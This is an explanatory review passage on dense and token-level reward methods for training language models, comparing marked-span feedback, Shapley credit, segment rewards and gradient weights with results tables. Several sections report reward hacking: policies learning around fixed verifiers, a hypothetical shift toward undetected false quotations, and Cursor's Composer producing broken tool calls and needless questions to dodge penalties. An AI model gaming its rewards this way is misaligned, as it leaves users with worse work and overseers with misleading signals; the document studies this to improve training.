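No metric of this kind existed outside translation, so Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o, as the annotator. It reads a prompt and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and then quotes the phrases that are good or poor according to the critique. For summaries, it may quote at most two of each. For programs, it also receives the test results and the error message, so its marks draw on evidence from running the code.

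An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to write the same critiques and lists. During PPO it marks every new answer, and a program looks for the quoted phrases in the text and assigns +1, −1 or 0 to each token. GPT-4o failed to quote the answer exactly in only 0.9% to 2.5% of cases. The critique is not used in the update, so it can help only by leading to a better choice of phrases.

Marking all the training data for three tasks cost about $73 at GPT-4o's prices, or less than half a cent per answer, whereas Wu and colleagues paid crowdworkers $1.65 per question. This process uses little human judgement. For each task, three people checked 100 marked answers, and they accepted 94% of the marks on code, 86% on summaries and 82% on general questions. This check measures whether people accept a mark once they see it, but it doesn't count the errors that the model missed. The translators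 in Riley and colleagues' study accepted many marks that they would not have made themselves.

The table compares the results with those of ordinary PPO. ROUGE-L is a version of ROUGE, the code scores are percentages of problems solved, and in AlpacaEval a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO, one reward | Marks made without reasoning | Marks made with reasoning |
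|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L (×100) | 19.5 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Code, average of four tests | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Code, HumanEval+ | 58.5 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, MBPP+ | 55.0 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 61.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

The full system beat PPO on every measure, but two of the gains were smaller than Wang and colleagues state in their text. They write that it gained 6.7 points on ROUGE-L and 3.6 on HumanEval+, while their tables show gains of 2.9 and 0.6. On HumanEval+, 0.6 points is one problem out of 164. They also report that training on summaries converged 22% faster, though each step took about 10% longer.

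The paper attributes the improvement to token-level credit and offers the 2.8-fold argument as theoretical support, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of where the reward is placed. The source of the feedback also differed, since the PPO reward model was trained on preference pairs and the marks came from GPT-4o. None of the baselines gives the sum of the same marks as a reward at the last token.

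The column without reasoning is more informative. There GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its choices, and the rewards were assigned to tokens in the same way. The policy scored below ordinary PPO on code and AlpacaEval, and its code score was lower than before training. Another dense baseline also scored below PPO. For that baseline, GPT-4o judged every clause of a summary or every block of a program, and a step reward model trained on those labels gave 25.4 on summaries and 60.3 on code. All these runs used dense rewards, so the quality of the marks must account for much of the difference between them.

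### Why fewer marks worked better

In the full system, about 30% of the tokens received a non-zero reward. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o label tokens individually, which gave about 70% of them a non-zero reward. The policy trained on these token labels reached a ROUGE-L of 19.6, almost the same as the supervised model it started from, compared with 29.1 for the policy trained on phrase labels.

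Most of the additional labels fell on verbs and function words. Words like "the" or "was" are hard to judge as good or bad in a summary, so these labels were close to arbitrary, yet each one affected the policy as strongly as a label on a false claim. The comparison shows that a denser reward can carry less information, but it does not prove that 30% is a good proportion, because the annotation method changed along with the number of labels.

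Changing the weights within the same phrases also had a large effect.

| Reward on summaries | ROUGE-L (×100) |
|---|---|
| Labels on individual tokens | 19.6 |
| Marked phrases, nouns and verbs ±1, other words ±0.2 | 23.7 |
| Marked phrases, reward falling from 1 to 0.1 along the phrase | 25.3 |
| Phrases from human feedback, every token ±1 | 28.6 |
| Phrases from GPT-4o, every token ±1 | 29.1 |

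Both alternative weightings scored below ordinary PPO's 26.2, although they used the same phrases as the version that had beaten it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the word classes and higher variance from the early tokens. The alternatives also shrink the total reward. With falling weights, a phrase gets 55% of the reward it gets with equal weights. The KL penalty may therefore have restrained those policies more, although the program adjusted that penalty during training.

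Only the last two rows directly compare human feedback with GPT-4o's. Human feedback scored half a point lower on ROUGE-L, which is too small a difference to rank them. For short summaries, replacing people with a model does not seem to have lowered ROUGE-L. But ROUGE-L counts shared wording, so it would not show a difference in accuracy.

### What a detector's mistakes do to the update

The trained Llama model is a much weaker annotator than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues compared its marks with GPT-4o's on the same answers. Precision is the share of tokens penalised by the Llama model that GPT-4o also marked as poor, and recall is the share of tokens marked as poor by GPT-4o that the Llama model also penalised. The lower rows apply these rates to a sample in which GPT-4o marked 100 tokens as poor.

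| | Code | Summaries | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on poor tokens | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Recall on poor tokens | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Poor tokens penalised | 71 | 43 | 22 |
| Poor tokens missed | 29 | 57 | 78 |
| Other tokens penalised | 14 | 31 | 26 |

On general questions the policy therefore receives more wrong penalties than right ones, but poor tokens still become less likely relative to the rest. If the sample has 1,000 tokens, a poor token receives −0.22 on average and any other token receives −26/900, or about −0.03. The difference is 0.19, compared with 0.70 for the code detector and 1.0 for a perfect detector. If the mistakes are random, the policy needs about twelve times as many samples on general questions as on code to tell poor tokens from acceptable ones with the same confidence.

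Under PPO, a false penalty also lowers the advantage estimates for earlier tokens. The value model can correct for this only if it has learned where the detector tends to be wrong.

The comparison with GPT-4o may understate the detector's accuracy, though. Of the 528 poor phrases the detector predicted for general questions, only 167 matched GPT-4o's exactly, and a shifted boundary counts as an error on every token involved. GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Some of the 26 "other" tokens may deserve their penalty, which would help explain why the policy improved at all. Petrushkov and colleagues found no benefit over self-training once half of the simulated marks were on wrong words.

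Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a wrong penalty corrupts the update, while a missing one only makes it sparser. This holds if the detector misses errors at random, but not if it always misses the same kind. Suppose that 20 of every 100 sentences a policy writes are false. Ten have a wrong date, which the detector always catches, and ten attribute a quotation to the wrong person, which it never catches. Recall starts at 50%. Once training removes the wrong dates, recall falls to zero, and the policy is rewarded as if it made no errors. If the policy can avoid the penalty by replacing a date with a quotation, false quotations increase. Recall measured before training therefore does not reliably predict what share of errors the detector will catch afterwards.

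### Detectors of false claims

False claims are the most obvious target for such a detector, since a claim has a definite place in the text and can often be checked against a source. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes TokenHD, a detector that predicts which tokens of an answer are hallucinated. TokenHD is meant for finding errors, but its developers note that the same approach could supply dense token-level rewards for training and for ranking answers, which would be more fine-grained than a score per response or per step. People rated the accuracy and completeness of its reference annotations on a five-point scale, with an advanced language model helping them verify the claims.

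Such a detector would need more than accuracy to work as a reward. If it subtracts a point for each false token and adds nothing for true ones, an answer with no claims gets the best possible score. The masked DPO of Gu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because it reduced the number of true claims as well as false ones. Also rewarding true sentences and completeness, as Wu and colleagues did, gives the model less incentive to leave out claims.

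### Sentence scores as weights

A detector's scores can also divide up the credit from another reward. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images and videos. An off-the-shelf verifier, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the policy's reasoning and gives each sentence a score $s$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the visual evidence supports the sentence and negative if the sentence is filler or hallucinated. Nobody marked spans for this. Human judgement enters through the training questions' reference answers and the researchers' instructions to the verifier.

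Each answer first receives a single advantage $A$, based mainly on whether the answer is correct, with smaller terms for format, length and the verifier's overall judgement. The sentence scores then distribute it over the tokens:

$$\hat A_t=A\,c_t,\qquad c_t=\frac{1+s_{\sigma(t)}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\big(1+s_{\sigma(t')}\big)}$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the sentence that contains token $t$. The weights $c_t$ average 1 and are never negative. Suppose a chain of reasoning has three sentences of equal length.

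| | Well supported | Hallucinated | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Weight $c_t$ | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Update if $A=+1$ | +1.50 | +0.33 | +1.17 |
| Update if $A=-1$ | −1.50 | −0.33 | −1.17 |

In a successful answer, this works as Kulkarni and Fazli intend, because the hallucinated sentence gets little credit for a result it did not help produce. But in a failed answer, the well-supported sentence gets the heaviest penalty, while the hallucinated one, which may have caused the failure, gets a light one. Reversing the weights when the advantage is negative would avoid this.

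Kulkarni and Fazli ran the control that most of this literature omits, in which the verifier still contributes to the whole-answer reward but every token gets the same advantage. The scores are percentages on three benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MMMU | EMMA | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 25.8 | 52.1 |
| Full method | 54.5 | 27.3 | 56.9 |
| Same advantage for every token | 54.2 | 26.0 | 55.8 |
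| No reward from the verifier | 54.1 | 25.7 | 55.5 |
| Verifier never updated | 53.8 | 26.1 | 55.3 |

Distributing the credit by sentence added 0.3 points on MMMU and a little over one point on the other two benchmarks. That is most of the total gain on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, but a small part of the gain on the others. The sentence scores add information that a uniform advantage lacks, so the effect comes from using the verifier to place the credit. The backward rule for failed answers may have reduced this effect.

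### Policies that learn around the detector

The last row of that table is also evidence about exploitation, the risk that had led DeepSeek to avoid learned step rewards. As a policy trains against a fixed verifier, its answers change until the verifier can no longer judge them reliably. On EMMA, training with the fixed verifier scored slightly higher than training with no verifier reward (26.1 compared with 25.7), a result Kulkarni and Fazli cite. On the other two benchmarks it scored slightly lower. The differences are small, but the fixed verifier evidently helped very little by the end of training.

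To fix this, they retrain the verifier every 100 steps. A program selects the answers with the highest and lowest total reward from each group of answers to the same question, and the verifier is trained with DPO on up to 2,000 such pairs. Correctness has the largest weight in the total, so a wrong answer that the verifier rates highly will normally be the rejected one. With this retraining, the policy's EMMA score rose to 27.3. That score is based on reference answers, so the policy must have improved at something other than getting high ratings from its verifier. The verifier's own scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points.

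The refresh relies on questions with known answers. For an open-ended request, the total reward would depend more on the verifier, and the refresh could reinforce the verifier's mistakes. The pairs also consist of complete answers, so the verifier learns which answer is better and only indirectly which sentence is unsupported.

When the verifier returns no sentence scores, a set of rules scores the sentences instead. A sentence gains 0.20 if it contains tags for an object and its position in the image and 0.15 if it contains a time tag, whether or not the tags are right. It loses 0.12 for phrases such as "maybe" or "not sure". These rules are easier to exploit than the verifier because a policy can raise its score by adding tags and removing honest doubt. Kulkarni and Fazli guard against part of this by penalising tags in answers that are supposed to be direct.

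Developers have seen this kind of behaviour outside the laboratory. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its model Composer on rewards based on real users' reactions. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of a post by the company, the model learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These rewards did not come from marked spans, but a detector that only penalises visible errors creates the same incentive, because it cannot penalise an edit that the model never makes.

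### A hint at the point of failure

Cursor added localised feedback for a later version. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one attempt at a programming task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes credit assignment especially hard. The company is particularly concerned with local faults, such as a bad tool call, a confusing explanation or a style violation.

Cursor corrects a fault with a text hint instead of turning it into a negative number. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that when the model makes a bad tool call, the training program pauses the run and inserts a short hint into the text, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. According to *Cursor’s Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the model with the hint then acts as a teacher for that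 message, while the ordinary reward for the complete task stays in place. The model learns to behave without the hint as it would have with it.

In the Canberra answer, a hint that the city dates from 1913 directly raises the probability of the right year, so it works more like a correction than a mark. The hint "check the founding date" helps if the model has learned the date and would use it when reminded. If the model hasn't learned the date, this hint doesn't give the teacher a better answer to pass on.

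## Dense rewards inferred without marked spans

Even Cursor's hints require the fault to have been located first. Other methods derive a reward for every token or segment from judgements of complete answers, without anyone marking where an answer is good or bad. They are therefore the closest thing to a control for training on marks. They should do about as well as marks if the benefit comes from density, and worse if location information helps. The control is imperfect because a large enough set of whole-answer judgements also contains information about location.

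### Two errors and one score

Suppose the Canberra answer also wrongly says that Parliament moved from Sydney instead of Melbourne. A reader takes off 0.8 points for the wrong year and 0.3 for the wrong city, but reports only the total.

| Founding year | Earlier seat of Parliament | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |

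A learner can work out from the first and last rows that the two errors together lower the score by 1.1 points. However, a penalty of 1.1 for the year and none for the city fits those two scores just as well as 0.8 for the year and 0.3 for the city. The learner can determine each penalty from the middle rows, because each of those answers contains only one error.

Real scores are noisy, so a learner needs more than four answers. Let each error occur in half of the answers, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two errors, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. To make a difference $D$ between the two costs twice as large as its standard error takes about

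$$n=\frac{32\,s^2}{D^2(1-\rho)}$$

scored answers. With $s=1$ and $D=0.5$, that is 128 answers if the errors occur independently. If 95% of answers contain either both errors or neither, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the number rises to 1,280. If the errors always occur together, no number is enough.

One marked answer locates both errors, but without a severity rating it doesn't show which error mattered more. Scores for varied answers do show this.

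Training a reward model on a large set of comparisons is in effect a regression of this kind, so the remaining problem is to extract the result from the trained model.

### Segment scores learned from preferences

A reward model can be trained from the start to score parts of an answer. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with ordinary preference pairs in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They first split each answer where the text becomes hard to predict. A token begins a new segment if the starting model's prediction for that position has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) above 1.75. After "The city was founded in", many years are plausible, so the year would probably start a new segment. The later pieces of a word or stock phrase are easy to predict, so they stay in the same segment as the earlier ones.

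The reward model then gives each of the $L$ segments a score $r_j$, and the average stands for the whole answer:

$$e(x,y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}r_j$$

Training fits these averages to the recorded preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If answers with a certain kind of segment keep losing comparisons, the model can reduce the loss by giving such segments low scores.

The preferences don't determine the absolute level of the segment scores, because adding a point to every score leaves the differences between averages, and therefore the loss, unchanged. During PPO, however, the policy maximises the sum of the segment scores, so the extra point would add 30 points to an answer of 30 segments but only 10 to an answer of ten. Yin and colleagues therefore normalise the scores. They fit the mean and spread of segment scores as a function of a segment's position in the answer, then subtract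 that mean and divide by that spread, so an average segment for its position earns about zero. Finally, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

The main experiment used the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi3-mini. AlpacaEval here refers to the length-corrected version, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. In both benchmarks, a language model compares the answers with those of a reference model.

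| Reward during PPO | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| One score per answer | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| A score per sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| A score per token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| A score per segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Segment scores averaged, given at the end | 27.2 | 30.9 | 2,079 |
| Whole-answer model applied to each segment | 14.4 | 11.1 | 691 |

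The sixth row is close to the run missing from Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment. The policy receives the segment-scoring reward model's result only at the end of the answer, and it does no better than with an ordinary whole-answer reward. Giving the same model's scores along the way added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. This suggests that the gain came from where the rewards were placed, although it could also reflect a difference in objectives, since one policy maximised an average and the other a sum of normalised scores.

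Denser rewards did not always help. Sentence and token rewards each beat the whole-answer reward on one of these benchmarks and lost to it on the other. With two other starting models, token rewards beat whole-answer rewards on both benchmarks, and segment rewards beat token rewards. The method in the last row did worse than no training at all. A reward model trained on complete answers evidently gives misleading scores to unfinished ones, at least when the policy receives those scores segment by segment.

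The details of the conversion mattered as much as the density. The segment policy scored 19.6 on AlpacaEval without normalisation and 17.3 when normalised with one mean and spread for all positions, both far below the score with the ordinary reward. How Yin and colleagues divided the reward within a segment also mattered.

| Reward within a segment | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
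|---|---|---|---|
| All of it at one token | 26.0 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
| The full amount on every token | 26.3 | 23.0 | 1,795 |
| Divided evenly among the tokens | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |

Repeating the full reward on every token changes the objective because the total then grows with length, like the span penalty in the earlier example. The schemes in the first and third rows give the same total reward for any given answer, so a perfect learner would treat them alike. But PPO produced answers that differed in length by 400 characters between the two schemes, and each policy scored higher on one of the two benchmarks.

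### Spreading a finished score

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary reward model and divides its score for the finished answer among the tokens. Since the parts add up to the original score, the ranking of answers doesn't change. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the test that best isolates the effect of density, a policy whose score is spread evenly over all its tokens, which adds no information about which parts of the answer are good or bad.

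Their own method uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide an answer's score among its parts, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose an answer consists of two faulty sentences. The reward model gives the first alone −0.6, the second alone −0.2, and both together −1.0. The first sentence adds −0.6 if it is added first and −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8 if it is added second, so its share is −0.7. The second adds −0.2 or −0.4, so its share is −0.3, and the two shares add up to the full score of −1.0.

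With $N$ parts, there are $2^N$ combinations to score, which is over a million for 20 sentences. Cao and colleagues therefore group the parts into a tree and treat most groups as blocks, so the number of scores grows only with the square of $N$. Each part's share becomes a reward at its last token.

The table gives the average score from the reward model used in training, on test prompts.

| Task and policy | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Divided by Shapley value |
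|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly over the text achieved about a third of the full gain on film reviews and 3% of it on summaries, and it hurt performance on helpful answers. Density alone therefore explains little of the gain here, and where the reward is placed matters even though nobody marked any spans.

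The size of the gap on summaries should be interpreted cautiously, because all three policies in each table row maximise the same total. The differences therefore reflect how well PPO learned under the settings Cao and colleagues chose. They kept these settings consistent across methods, but Wu and colleagues found that a reward at the end needs a different $\lambda$ from a dense one. In comparisons judged by other language models, the Shapley policy beat the end-reward policy 61.2% of the time on summaries and 56.3% of the time on helpful answers.

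Cao and colleagues score a subset of the parts by replacing the others with blanks. Reward models aren't normally trained on such texts, and the procedure measures the effect of including a sentence at all. If the reward model favours detail, a false sentence about the founding of Canberra can receive credit because a blank would score lower. An older method, attention-based credit (ABC), avoids the extra scoring and divides the reward according to how much attention the reward model's last layer gives each token. Attention is never negative, so no token in a good answer can receive a penalty. In Cao and colleagues' example, much of the credit goes to the final full stop.

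Ideally, they note, the policy itself would fill the gaps, and a subset's value would be the average score of the results. Sampling continuations, as He and Li did for reasoning steps, comes closer to this. It requires no marks or blanks, but an answer of 20 sentences has 20 points to sample from. At He and Li's 128 continuations per point, assigning credit within one answer takes 2,560 continuations. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) lists this kind of sampling, along with extra reward models and discriminators, among the burdens that complicate training with token-level rewards. Sampling is most practical where a program can check the final answer with little compute, as in mathematics.

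### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, object to dividing a score directly among tokens. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and a single word often can't be judged good or bad on its own. They argue that assigning credit more finely than these judgements support amplifies the noise in the reward model. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

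For the first stage, a program replaces one sentence at a time with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change. A regression turns these observations into an influence vector $v_i$ for sentence $i$, the direction in meaning along which the score rises fastest. A bargaining formula then gives each sentence a positive number $u_i$ and the share

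$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R$$

of the total score $R$. In the second stage, a small network predicts how to divide each share among the tokens.

Unlike Shapley values, these shares always have the same sign as $R$, so a false sentence in an answer with a positive score receives a positive reward, which may be no smaller than a true sentence's. If the influence vectors are at right angles, the bargaining formula reduces to $u_i=\lVert v_i\rVert$, the length of the vector. A false sentence whose correction would raise the score by a point can then have as long a vector as a true sentence whose corruption would lower it by a point, so the first stage identifies the sentences that affect the score without distinguishing those that raise it from those that lower it.

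Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on requests for help and harmless answers, then compared policies in pairs. Each cell shows the full method's win and loss percentages.

| Full method against | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 53.0–36.5 | 51.1–39.5 |
| Attention-based credit | 51.5–38.0 | 48.7–43.8 |
| Shapley values | 48.1–43.1 | 45.8–44.1 |
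| Sentence stage alone | 54.5–35.4 | 49.5–44.6 |
| Token stage alone | 48.6–41.6 | 52.2–43.5 |

The lead over Shapley values is narrow. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method over both the sentence stage alone and the ordinary reward by about the same margin, which suggests that dividing the score among sentences did little by itself to improve the answers. The reward model, however, ranks the two stages in the opposite order.

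The main argument for sentence-level rewards is therefore stability. Early in training, the PPO objective jumped by about 0.011 per step with the ordinary reward, 0.006 with the token stage alone and 0.001 with the full method. By the end, the full method's jumps were only about a third smaller than the ordinary reward's (0.007 against 0.011). Chen and colleagues also report that token-level methods can collapse at higher learning rates.

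### Weights from the reward model's gradient

A reward model's gradients also show how its score would respond to a small change at each position of the answer, and one backward pass computes them. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use these gradients to decide how strongly GRPO should update each token.

At each position, they estimate from the gradient what the score would be if the policy had written a different token there. Let $p(b)$ be the policy's probability for token $b$, and $C(b)$ its estimated score minus the average over all tokens the policy might have written. Raising the probability of the token actually written, $a$, then changes the estimated reward in proportion to

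$$\delta=p(a)\,C(a)-\sum_b p(b)^2\,C(b)$$

The second term is needed because raising one probability lowers the others. Suppose the policy gives 1788 a probability of 60% and 1913 a probability of 40%, and the gradient gives them scores of −1 and +1. The average weighted by probability is −0.2, so $C$ is −0.8 for 1788 and 1.2 for 1913. If the policy wrote 1788, $\delta$ is −0.48 + 0.096, or about −0.38, so making that year more likely would lower the reward.

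The weight of a token in an answer with advantage $A$ is

$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A\delta_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{A\delta_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can become. They average 1, and in the main runs no token gets more than 4. With $\tau=1$ and $A=-1$, the wrong year receives 1.47 times the weight of a neutral token, so it bears more of the blame for a bad answer. With $A=+1$ it receives 0.68 times that weight and so less of the credit for a good one. Kulkarni and Fazli's rule gets the second case right but reverses the first. Even here, though, a wrong year in a good answer becomes more likely, only more slowly than the words around it. A mark could make it less likely.

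The comparisons below start from the same version of Qwen3-14B-Base. AlpacaEval gives plain win rates here, without the correction for length.

| Weight of each token | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.0 | 3.2 | 6.53 |
| Equal (ordinary GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 | 7.70 |
| Gradient weights | 49.6 | 39.3 | 7.99 |
| The same weights, shuffled within each answer | 32.6 | 27.0 | 7.51 |
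| Gradient size only, ignoring direction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.71 |
| Change in score from one unfinished text to the next | 13.2 | 22.3 | 6.93 |

Shuffling keeps the weights and changes only which tokens receive them. It more than erased the gain, so the benefit came from putting the weights on the right tokens. In the fifth row, misplaced weights left the answers worse than before reinforcement learning.

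RED, the method in the last row, rewards changes in the score of the unfinished answer, much like the toxicity reward of Wu and colleagues, which worked well. RED probably did worse because half a text can already be toxic, whereas a general reward model has little basis for scoring half an answer.

This was the most favourable of four settings. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the gains over GRPO were 0.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.3 on Arena-Hard, each smaller than the variation between training runs. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.9 or 5.5 points on AlpacaEval, depending on the starting version. The method adds only 6 to 9% to the computing time, but the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

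### Replaying an answer with the verifier's message

Some tasks have a checking program that returns more than a score. For example, if a model writes a database query for a table called "telefone" when the table is called "phone", the database returns an error message. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MRTPO, a method that uses such messages to assign credit to tokens.

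The policy reads its own finished answer twice. The first time, the prompt also contains the information from all the checks, such as the required format, the error message and the correct query. The second time, the program leaves out the information from one check. At each token, it compares the policy's two sets of next-token probabilities and computes a distance $q_t$ between 0 and 1. With the error message in the prompt, the policy no longer expects "telefone" at that point, so the distance there is large. Each check has its own advantage, and the weight of that advantage at token $t$ is

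$$w_t=0.5+0.5\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average distance over the answer. A token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5, and a token that the message doesn't affect gets 0.5.

No one marks a span, but a message that names the missing table gives much more information than a number, and the correct query gives even more. The method therefore adds information about where the error is, using feedback that people or programs already provide for other reasons.

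The policy's predictions are a reasonable guide to location. Zhai and colleagues tested this on instructions that a program can check by reading a known part of the answer. When an answer ended with a certain phrase as instructed, about 40% of the total distance fell on that phrase, which made up 4% of the tokens. For bullet points, one of the two models did no better than an even spread. When required text was missing, leaving human annotators no words to mark, the distance moved to where the text should have been, such as the first token of an answer that lacked quotation marks.

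Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 71.6% accuracy on six database-query tests when every token received the same advantage, and 73.2% with the new weights. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depended entirely on which tokens received which weights, as it did with the gradient weights. One joint set of weights for all three checks gave 72.6%.

The gains were larger on one test of following several instructions at once, where two models improved by 2.4 and 3.2 points. Gains in calling software tools ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points, and the main benefit was faster learning. After ten training steps, the policy with the new weights used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for the policy with equal weights. Replaying answers made each training step 10 to 20% slower.

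Self-distillation also gives the policy extra information, but trains it to imitate the predictions it makes with that information, much like Cursor's hints. On database queries, a version that was given full worked solutions reached 71.5% with the 7-billion-parameter model. With a smaller model it reached 59.0%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary GRPO. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a policy needs only the information its checks already use. But self-distillation also replaced the reward with imitation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much information is enough.

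### Inferred credit against human marks

None of these studies trained a policy on human marks for the same task, so none directly tested whether inferred credit can replace marks. Their results also cannot be compared with those of Wu and colleagues, because the tasks and models differ too much.

The controls show that a policy has to receive credit in roughly the right places, not just more often. Spreading a score evenly helped on only one of three tasks, and shuffling the weights removed the gain in both studies that tried it. But these methods located the right places without marked spans, using either reward models trained on whole answers or the policy's own reaction to an error message. So when training on marked spans beats an ordinary reward at the end of the answer, some of that gain might be available without the marks. A fairer baseline for the fine-grained policy of Wu and colleagues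 would have been a policy trained with their preference model, with its score divided across the answer by one of these methods.

That competing method was probably at a disadvantage, because the preference model chose correctly only 57.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues' reward model for summaries reached about 74%. Dividing up a wrong score does not correct it, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. If the people who compared answers never noticed that 1788 was wrong, the reward model will not have learned to penalise it, and neither its gradient nor its Shapley values will identify the error.

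Marks should therefore have the greatest advantage for errors that readers overlook unless asked to check each sentence, and for faults that nearly always occur together. Ordinary comparisons can detect a fault that readers notice and that appears in only some answers, such as a rude opening or a missing greeting. A method that divides the resulting score among the parts of an answer then has a good chance of penalizing the right part.
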